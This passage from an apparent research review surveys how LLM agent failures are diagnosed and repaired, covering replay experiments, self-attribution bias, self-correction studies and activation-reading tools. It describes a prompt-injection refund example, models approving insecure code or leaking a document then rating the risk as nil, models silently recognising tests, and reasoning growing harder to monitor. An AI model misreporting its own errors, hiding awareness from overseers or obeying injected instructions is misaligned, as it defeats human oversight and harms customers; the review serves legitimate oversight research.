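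No diagnoser was continuing the conversation in which the failure happened, so the study didn't test how well a model diagnoses its own failure within that conversation. Haiku diagnosed 11 runs by agents that also used Haiku, and Luna diagnosed 10 by agents that also used Luna, in each case as a fresh copy of the model. The published scores combine these runs with the others.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

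Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that explain failures well can prevent them. A supervisor watched each run without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, but it could intervene only once. The researchers then measured the effect by replay, as before. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs to test for false alarms as well.

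Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failures:

| Model | After the run | During the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's difference was statistically significant. Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, so it detected that something was wrong. But it often intervened too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it acted before the step it named in its later diagnosis. In 81% of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, while the other supervisors did this in 41–48%. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake.

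Knowing that a run had failed seems to have helped Sol choose the right moment, which fits the research on hindsight. Having fewer steps to choose from during the live run does not explain the gap, because in 90% of its valid diagnoses after the fact, Sol chose a step at which it could also have intervened live. But three of the four models showed no clear gap, so the effect may be peculiar to Sol.

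DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with publicly available weights, was one of the two best live supervisors, with an effect of +43.5 on the failing runs. It had also been the agent in most of those runs, with no reasoning. As the supervisor, it used its highest reasoning setting. A fresh copy of a model can therefore prevent many of that model's failures when the copy uses more reasoning. This test can't separate the benefit of the extra reasoning from that of the fresh context.

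### Other ways to intervene

DoVer first splits a run wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan may fail for its own reason. For each part, a model proposes a diagnosis and edits an instruction or plan accordingly. The agents then continue from the edit three times. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but still failed and made little progress. Most remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edit.

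On one set of 99 edits, 16.2% of the diagnoses were validated, 21.2% were refuted and 57.6% were inconclusive. One refuted diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had been unable to find a file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened, and the run failed again. In one inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

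A replay can fail because the repair was impossible or badly designed, even though the diagnosis was right. Calling a diagnosis "refuted" after a failed replay is also too strong when the run contains two errors that would each have caused the failure on their own.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to improve the diagnosis. It identifies a suspected step, applies a correction designed for that diagnosis, and replays the run. If the replay succeeds, it compares the failed and successful runs before making its final choice of step. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model.

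Causal Agent Replay, Shah's program, can work without a proposed correction by letting the agent decide again at each step and measuring how often the run still goes wrong. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey, then calls the refund tool. Rerunning only the tool call would change little, because the agent has already decided. Shah has tested the program only on simple artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

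Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every response from models and tools. In a replay, it supplies the recorded responses up to the suspected step, then lets the agents continue live with an instruction that addresses the symptom. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. The targeted interventions used both a better-chosen step and more specific guidance, so the experiment can't show which helped.

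Removing steps from a failed run can also help diagnose it. Wang and colleagues replayed shortened versions of failed coding runs to find a few steps that were enough to reproduce the failure. The median run shrank from 129 steps to eight. In a related experiment, they injected faults into successful runs and asked a model to find them by reading the traces. It named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. A developer could start with the few steps that reproduce the failure instead of asking a model to search the whole trace.

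### Whether the replay restores the same run

A replay can help explain the original failure only if it restores the original conditions. To test whether a replay did this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each snapshot and compared what happened next with the live run. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference came from the environment and not from a language model.

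The restored snapshots looked identical to the originals, but their continuations diverged from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshots did not include the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers, so a tool that had failed in the live run could work in the replay. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position too, every continuation matched.

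Comparing the restored copies with each other or comparing final scores would not have exposed the problem, because all five copies of each snapshot agreed and the scores never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the live run. They point out that DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay do not report one.

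Even if a snapshot is faulty, comparing a placebo and a repair that both start from it is a fair test of the repair in the restored situation. But that situation may differ from the one in which the agent failed, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's behavior.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that the answer also depends on what the investigator compares. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in a collection from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as music and email. The table shows how many reruns matched the original, first with the original settings restored and then with the random number generator also reset before every interaction.

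| What had to match | Settings restored | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most mismatches in the first row were small differences in the text about when a login would expire. They didn't affect the recorded code, but a live agent reads that text and might react to it.

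A replay can pass every check and still be missing something. In one run, the two versions had matching output, databases and test results. Liu and Lu then added a program that logged out and tried to use an earlier login, which worked in one version but not the other. Resetting the generator had made repeated logins produce the same access code, so logging out of one canceled the other. The checks missed this because none of them covered the list of canceled codes.

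The model is another source of variation. Shah notes that models running on a provider's servers can answer differently even at temperature zero, partly because their calculations depend on which other requests the server is handling. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can reproduce a run exactly. With a hosted model, an investigator has to run several continuations and compare success rates.

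### Emails, payments and changing websites

Restoring a simulated office is easy, but many agents act in the real world. ReplayRCA restores a run by repeating the agent's recorded actions, including its refunds and emails. In a real company, this would refund customers twice and send them duplicate emails. Shah similarly leaves real tools with side effects out of the scope of Causal Agent Replay.

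SymTrace supplies recorded responses instead of repeating earlier actions. But after the intervention, the agent may make a request with no recorded response, so the request has to go to the live service. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay, which made the replay fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure or the repair.

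Coding agents are better suited to replay. Wang and colleagues started each replay in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, and repeated the agent's commands and file edits. They counted a repair only if a second replay also passed. But a container can't restore outside conditions such as the load on a shared server.

A placebo helps when outside conditions change, if it runs at about the same time as the repair. If a website has become slower, for example, the placebo and the repair will both encounter the slower site. But a placebo can't restore the original conditions when a page has disappeared or a customer has already read an email. For such failures, an investigator can build a simulated copy of the service or test the diagnosis on later cases of the same kind.

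Agents also need software that can save and restore their state. The published Who&When logs contain only the agents' messages, so Ma and colleagues could not replay those runs. They had to add checkpoints to the two agent systems they studied, which took considerable engineering work, and then run the tasks again.

### A successful repair may not reveal the original cause

Huang and colleagues repaired errors that a model had judged were not decisive. In four of the seven combinations they tested, these repairs rescued 23.0 to 46.2 percentage points more failures than unchanged replays did. Either the judging model underestimated the effect of many of the errors, or the corrections helped in some other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and in a short run on a multiple-choice question, a good step from a capable model may lead the agent to the right answer regardless of what went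 wrong earlier.

The problem is clearer in tests where the cause is known. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer a question through a series of searches. They changed a fact in the results of one search, let the agent continue, and then used repairs to look for the altered search. In 51 failures where the second search was the altered one, redoing one search and leaving the others as recorded identified the right search 59% of the time. On the same failures, redoing one search and letting the agent repeat everything after it identified the right search only 14% of the time.

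The second method tests the earliest search first. Redoing the first search also makes the agent repeat the second, this time with the correct fact, so the answer improves and the method identifies the first search as the cause. The same distortion led Shah to look for the latest step at which deciding again still helps. Leaving the other searches unchanged avoids this distortion, but was not significantly more accurate than a model that only read the trace and was right 49% of the time.

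Some failures have no turning point. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from a given point with its chance of failing from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 had a point after which failure became much more likely. In five, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so the task was probably too hard for it. The other seven gave unstable results.

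Even when a turning point exists, several repairs may work. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 can repair the run. Only the earlier step would count as decisive under the usual definition, but causal repair can give both full credit. Either repair is enough for this customer, but if the developer only corrects the refund, the agent may skip the policy again with the next customer.

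## When the diagnoser is the agent that failed

The diagnosers in the ReplayRCA experiments all read the failed run as outsiders. In everyday use, people often ask the agent itself what went wrong, in the same conversation as the failure. The agent then answers while it can see its earlier reasoning, which the harness has marked as the agent's own words. Several studies suggest that this makes a model more lenient toward its own mistakes, although most of them test narrower tasks than diagnosis, such as rating a piece of code or correcting a sum.

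### Rating its own work

Chat models receive text in labeled turns. Some turns belong to the user and some to the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions in three arrangements:

- The action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, as it would for a fresh copy.
- The action appears in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
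- The model takes the action and rates it within a single response.

In one test by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software issues and rated how likely they were to be correct. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked. The AUROC, here the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one, was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same response. In the last two cases, ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, which is the worse kind of error for a diagnoser because it needs to recognize broken work.

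The models were also more lenient about safety. In one setting, the researchers planted comments in a project's files that led a model to write insecure code. The model was then five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking the document. Shifts toward strictness were five to ten times less common.

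Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference. Average ratings of the same insecure code were typically within half a point of each other, whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Placing the code in the model's own turn mattered much more, but mainly when the model had actually written it. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models somehow recognize their own work. This pattern was weaker in some computer-use tests, where ratings shifted even for actions the model had not generated. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

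A developer who tests a self-checking agent on other models' stored mistakes could easily miss this problem, because the agent would score 0.99 in the test but 0.89 in use.

The conversations in these tests were short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also measured ratings, and nobody asked a model what had caused a failure, so the study's relevance to naming causes is an inference. In the timeout example, the inference is that an agent that overrates its slow function would have more reason to suspect the server.

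### Actor and observer

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask what agents see as the causes of failures. When code times out in one of their examples, the agent that ran it blames the server, and the agent reviewing it blames the code. Psychologists call the human version actor-observer asymmetry. People tend to explain their own failures by circumstances, such as traffic, and other people's by character, such as laziness.

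The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures that could plausibly be the fault of either the agent or something outside it. Half involve a person and an agent, and half involve an agent that plans and another that carries out the plan. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the actor, with a prompt telling it to reflect on its own work, and once as the observer, with a prompt telling it to audit someone else's. Each time, it had to choose between an internal and an external cause. An "outward shift" in the table means the model chose the external cause as actor and the internal one as observer.

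| Model | Person and agent: outward shift | Person and agent: agent blamed in both roles | Two agents: outward shift | Two agents: opposite shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 94% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 72% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 79% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 83% | 31% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 74% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 51% | 29% | 3% |

Chance alone should shift a model's answers about as often in one direction as in the other. Between two agents, every model's answers shifted outward more often than inward, by 13 to 26 percentage points.

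When a person was involved, the models mostly blamed the agent in both roles, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of cases. The accounts may lean that way, since GPT-5.1 wrote them, or the models may be reluctant to blame a user. Such reluctance would also lead to misdiagnosis, because self-blame can hide a cause as effectively as excuses can. If the customer's vague instruction caused the timeout, an agent that apologizes and rewrites its function leaves the instruction unchanged, and the next agent will have the same trouble. This is one reason engineers prefer blameless postmortems.

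The models in this test had not done the work they were judging. A prompt assigned them the role of actor, so the experiment shows the effect of being given that role, not of having made the mistake. Because the failures were deliberately ambiguous, the experiment also can't show which role led to better answers.

A second experiment used failures with known causes. A small model answered questions from financial documents or databases after a search step had supplied evidence. Failures were labeled external if necessary evidence was missing and internal if the evidence was complete, and a third label covered correct answers. Three other models, reading these records from a single viewpoint, chose the right label in 44–53% of the financial cases and 34–48% of the database cases.

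Li and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write down the reaction its role suggests, argue against it from the evidence, and then decide. Its accuracy on the two tasks was 71.2% and 61.4%. The training used thousands of examples of the same tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with them. Changing the model's role still changed its answer in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases.

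Models don't necessarily favor themselves as much as people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a foraging game that 764 people had played. Each partner chose how far to venture toward richer but more dangerous ground. The pair shared the result and then divided the credit or blame. People claimed a larger share of the credit for successes than of the blame for losses, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for agents.

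After a loss, people who had taken more risk than their partner accepted more of the blame, by 0.066 for each step of extra risk, compared with only 0.036 for agents. So although the agents were less biased in their own favor, they were no better at assigning blame to the riskier choice. This is only weak evidence about failure diagnosis, because all the agents used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a foraging game is very different from debugging.

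### Correcting errors without outside help

Research on whether a model can correct itself began with simpler tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, had them review their answers, and then had them answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

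Earlier papers, including the one on Reflexion, had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues found that those gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. An agent whose test has timed out has less help than this, but more than an agent with no feedback. The timeout signals that something is wrong, so the agent won't spoil a run that had already succeeded, but it still has to find the error.

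*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this finding, reporting that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero. Zero temperature alone can't be enough, because Huang and colleagues used it for two of their models and accuracy still fell. The wording of the prompt may matter more, since a question like "are you sure?" can suggest that the answer is wrong.

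Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated what a model knows from whether it uses that knowledge. Tsui placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The difference is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

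If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. The models could correct the same errors when they appeared in a user's message, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People rarely write "wait, that's wrong" in the polished answers that models learn from, and the median answer in several common training sets contains no such phrase. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

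Tsui also found a trace of the effect inside two small models. Let h be a model's activations at the last word of the error. The average difference between the two positions is

d = (1/N) × Σ (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's turn)

where N is the number of examples. Subtracting a multiple of d while a model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more of these errors, in most of the tests. The value of d came from one set of problems and also worked on others, so it seems to represent whose turn it is and not the subject of the error. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, which suggests that it works in another way.

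Those errors were planted, and Tsui reports a much smaller benefit for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, or attributing the errors to a user may not have been enough to make them check. A fresh copy of the model is therefore likely to find only some of the mistakes that the agent can't see.

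Models can do better than the term "blind spot" suggests. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models and found that the models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the mistake and sometimes by continuing with the right value. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui's measure compares two rates, and a model with a large blind spot may still correct many errors.

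### The same claim under another label

An agent can finish a task by continuing with the right value, but a diagnosis has to say what was wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, therefore counted only explicit corrections. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model continued without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, in some conditions after repeating the claim verbatim in a user's message, a tool's result or a block of stored memory. The table shows how often each model named the claim and rejected it.

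| Model and task | Audit only | Copy in user's message | Copy in tool result | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best label raised the rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 points. The last row shows one of the two exceptions, a reasoning model that already found most of the errors. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found every error in all conditions of a small additional test.

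Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could explain the gain even if the label had no effect. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 points. Other tests with Qwen suggest that the markup and the role each contribute to the gain. Putting plain markup with no role around the copied claim raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and presenting the claim as memory raised the rate to 70.0%.

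Asking a model to doubt itself worked much less well. When warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen identified the false claim in only 3.3% of cases, fewer than with the ordinary request. It usually worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false step, and the accuracy of its final answers hardly changed between conditions. Chen and colleagues think the model lacks a way to treat one of its own thoughts as a separate object it can reject.

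The technique doesn't solve diagnosis, because someone has to know which claim is false before copying it. The test also included only problems on which the model had already failed to correct itself, with 30 for each combination. The protection from the external label also depends on the model being allowed to disagree. In a related test, Qwen adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3% of cases, but in 70% after a single instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

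### The same conversation or a fresh copy

If labels matter this much, a fresh copy of the model, given the whole work as a document, should find more errors than the copy that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work, including Python functions, tutorials and scripts for talks. Each piece contained five planted errors.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Reports that were correct | F1 |
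|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the first two columns. The difference between a first review in the same session and a review in a new session that was given only the work is small enough to be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the same session was clearly worse than a review in a new one (p = 0.004), though the two also differed in the language of the review.

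An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session over a single review. Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that it rested on the first of three runs and that the records of one same-session run could not be verified. The remaining evidence is a single study with uncertain records.

Song planted the errors, so Claude was reviewing mistakes it had not made. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when a model rated another model's code placed in its own turn, so Song's test may understate how much a fresh session helps an agent review its own mistakes.

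### Why a convincing explanation can be false

An agent could be free of these biases and still give the wrong reason for what it did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain their judgments with whatever reason seems plausible. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

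Language models can also give reasons that don't match what influenced their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues cite this study along with later work that found similar mismatches in reasoning models.

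Suppose the coding agent compared every record with every other because it had read a comment saying that customer files were small. When asked later why it did this, it might say instead that it had put readability first. Programmers often have good reason to do that, so the answer probably wouldn't raise suspicion. By then the agent also knows that the test timed out, and this can bias its account, as hindsight biases a person's.

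A model explaining a mistake it made earlier in the same conversation still has intermediate results from that work in a cache, so its explanation could in principle draw on the computation that produced the mistake. But people who train models can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible, so training does little to encourage accurate reports of that computation.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts avoids the problem of after-the-fact explanations, but as models improve, that reasoning may contain less of what led to a mistake. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

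### Training models to confess

One response is to train models to report honestly on their own behavior, as OpenAI researchers have tried to do with "confessions". Khullar and colleagues found the bias when the behavior was implicitly presented as the model's own, and they count confessions among the monitoring methods that present it this way. They did not test a model trained to confess, and such training might well counteract the leniency.

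Even an honest agent can report only the causes it knows about. A confession could help when an agent knows that it skipped a test or invented a number. But if the agent wrongly believes that the function it wrote is fast, a sincere report will leave out the cause.

### Translating activations into text

Another response is to examine the model's activations instead of asking it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic built from two copies of the model under study:

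1. The first copy receives the activations at one point in the text and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only this description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

This method differs from asking a model to explain itself because a plausible description earns no reward if it carries no information about the activations. It also produces readable text and doesn't need people to label examples, unlike the probes that pick out a failing step.

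Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, the descriptions showed this recognition on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. In another test, agents did better with the tool than without it when investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

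To diagnose the timeout, an investigator could apply the tool at the step where the agent wrote the slow function. If the resulting description mentioned small customer files, that would suggest the misleading comment was the cause, even if the agent never wrote down its assumption that the files were small. The investigator could then remove the comment and replay the run.

The replay would be essential because the descriptions are sometimes false. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text", but the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. The commentary adds that a description depends on which layer of the model the tool reads, and warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking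 descriptions, since it might learn to satisfy the reader.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic increasingly needs to find the root causes of its models' unwanted behavior, including breaking into real computer systems during security tests. Some of the company's monitors are now built on tools that translate activations, but its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. Like the probes, the tools require access to a model's activations, though Anthropic has released versions for popular open models.

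### What only the agent may know

Despite these problems, there is good reason to ask the agent that failed, because it may have information that an outsider lacks. Many traces leave out the model's private reasoning or the text or images it received at each step. The TraceElephant experiments showed how much worse an outside diagnoser does without the inputs. If the harness discards them after the run, the agent in its original conversation may be the only diagnoser that still has them.

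The agent can also check short-lived evidence, such as the server's load, before it disappears. Asking the agent a follow-up question takes little extra compute, because the system has already processed the conversation.

Song's results only slightly support the idea that context helps a reviewer. Reviewers in the same session found 18% of the errors about how the work would function in its intended setting, compared with 13% in a new session, but Song did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Giving a new session the original request did not help. These reviewers were checking finished work, though, and an agent's context should matter more for explaining why it took a particular step.

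Better records would remove part of the agent's advantage. If the harness saves everything the model received and wrote, a fresh copy of the model can read the same text without a label marking it as the copy's own. The agent can supply facts, such as which files it read and what the server returned, and let the copy or a different model judge what caused the failure.

None of the studies of bias tests this division of labor, or compares the three diagnosers on failures that the agent caused itself.

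| Study | Did the judge make the mistake? | Same conversation compared with a fresh one? | What did the judge have to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Yes, in the main tests | Yes | Rate an action |
| Li and colleagues | No | No, a prompt set the role | Choose an internal or external cause |
| Tsui | Rarely | No, the error changed turns | Reach the right answer |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No, the claim changed labels | Reject a false claim |
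| Song | No | Yes | Find errors in finished work |

A direct test would use runs that an agent failed without any planted error. The agent would diagnose each run in its original conversation, while a fresh copy of the agent and a different model would each diagnose it from a complete trace. The experimenters would then score each correction by replay, as Canale and Soulis did. ReplayRCA already provides most of what they would need, but they would have to add a diagnoser that continues the failed conversation and collect enough failures for each model to tell a real difference from chance.

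## From diagnosis to repair

Suppose a support agent keeps giving customers an outdated refund policy. The failing step is easy to find, because the trace shows the agent retrieving the old document. A developer could replace the document, change the rule that selected it, or tell the agent to check dates, but knowing which step failed isn't enough to tell which of these would work. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar example to argue that locating a failure and choosing a repair are separate problems.

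### Kinds of self-fix

An agent's fix to itself can affect a single attempt or every future job. The table shows the main kinds of fix, along with a plain retry, for the coding agent whose test timed out.

| Response | Example | What it affects | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | Run the same test again | This attempt | A chance slip or an overloaded server |
| Retry with a hint | "Use a lookup table" | This attempt | A mistake the agent can avoid once told |
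| Stored lesson | A note that this customer's files hold 20,000 records | Later jobs that load the note | A fact the agent lacked |
| Edited prompt or tool description | A batch size in every task instruction | Every later job | Missing or ambiguous instructions |
| Changed harness code | A check of the server's load before each test | Every later job | A fault in the software around the model |
| Retraining | Practice on examples of fast code | Every later job that uses the model | A mistake the model repeats despite clear instructions and working tools |

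Choosing the wrong repair can hide the cause. If a database tool returns old addresses, training the model to double-check every address may reduce the errors, but the tool stays broken for everyone else who uses it. Lasting fixes are also harder to test and undo. Deleting a note takes a moment, while retraining can cause unintended changes in behavior, and new harness code can remove a safety check.

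### Telling the agent what went wrong

Verbal self-diagnosis by agents began with Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The agent reflects on each failed attempt and writes advice for the next one, but the model itself doesn't change.

Later that year, Tyen and colleagues studied finding an error and correcting it as separate abilities. Models were poor at finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct it once told where it was. The researchers kept everything before the mistake, had the model write a different step in its place, and let it continue. This suggested that locating mistakes more accurately would lead to better repairs.

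Later work with agents supports this only in part. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of advice on 123 failed customer-service runs by Qwen3.7-max. Each method allowed up to three more attempts.

| What the agent received | All 123 failures repaired | 83 banking failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 26.5% |
| The evaluator's report on the last attempt | 39.0% | 20.5% |
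| Reflexion's advice | 44.7% | 26.5% |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| AgentTether's diagnosis, with reminders during the run | 69.1% | 59.0% |

Reflexion repaired only two more runs than plain retries did, and none of the difference came from banking tasks. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and the agent could not close the account. When the agent tried to repair its own run, it blamed the account information and repeated the incomplete call.

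Causes like this one are easy to miss because they come early. In the 78 banking failures with a wrong or missing action, the first such error came a median of four, and as many as 26, required steps before the symptom.

AgentTether turns the run into a graph and uses a detector trained on successful runs to mark its unusual parts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the agent's, then reads those parts and diagnoses the cause. Reflexion uses the agent's own model for diagnosis. The change of model can't explain the whole gain, because the rest of the system repaired only 46.3% of failures without the trained detector. But the detector's top choice was a median of 5.5 steps from the first wrong action, hardly closer than the 6.0 steps for a simple rule that favors late steps. The detector may help mainly by marking a wider region for the model to examine, which contained the first wrong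 action in 71.8% of runs.

### Matching the repair to the cause

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagnosis to choose among four repairs for agents that answer questions by searching documents. A small trained model identifies the type of failure and the step where it began. The system keeps the work before that step and applies the repair for that type.

| Type of failure | Matching repair | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
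|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Wrong conclusion from sufficient evidence | Reason again from the last sound step | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Sensible query that missed the evidence | Rephrase the query and fetch more documents | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Misguided query | Plan a new search | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| All | | 22.1% | 10.5% |

Starting over repaired 6.9% to 16.6% of failures, depending on the agent and its model, so a wrong diagnosis was about as useful as none. The comparison in the table is less certain than it looks, though, because "correct" means only that the diagnosis matched the label given by a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Confusing failures may also be harder both to diagnose and to repair, which would produce a gap even if the diagnosis had no effect. In a better test, the researchers removed the diagnosis by replacing the four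 repairs with a generic one, and the gain in correct answers on the hardest set of questions fell from 11.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

DAAF, the system by Yuan and colleagues, learns which repairs work by trying them. People prepare the possible edits in advance, such as replacing a support manual with a step-by-step workflow, adding a reminder to verify results, or turning off parallel tool calls. During training, the researchers applied five edits in varying orders to an agent on 220 telephone-support tasks, in 5,280 runs overall. They estimated each edit's effect with the Shapley method, which credits an edit even when it helps only in combination with others. Such combinations seem common. An edit changed the outcome in 11.4% of cases when applied alone and 31.0% when added to others, although some of these changes were probably due to chance.

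After training, DAAF uses a new run to predict the effect of each edit without rerunning anything. It then chooses one edit, recommends no change, or reports that it can't decide. The researchers tested it on 114 new tasks, 83 of which the agent had failed.

| Method | Chose an edit known to work | Failed tasks repaired | Working tasks that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | – | 12.1% | 26.9% |
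| Fresh copy of the agent's model chooses | 41.0% | 35.7% | 19.4% |
| DAAF without training on the effects of edits | – | 4.4% | 24.7% |
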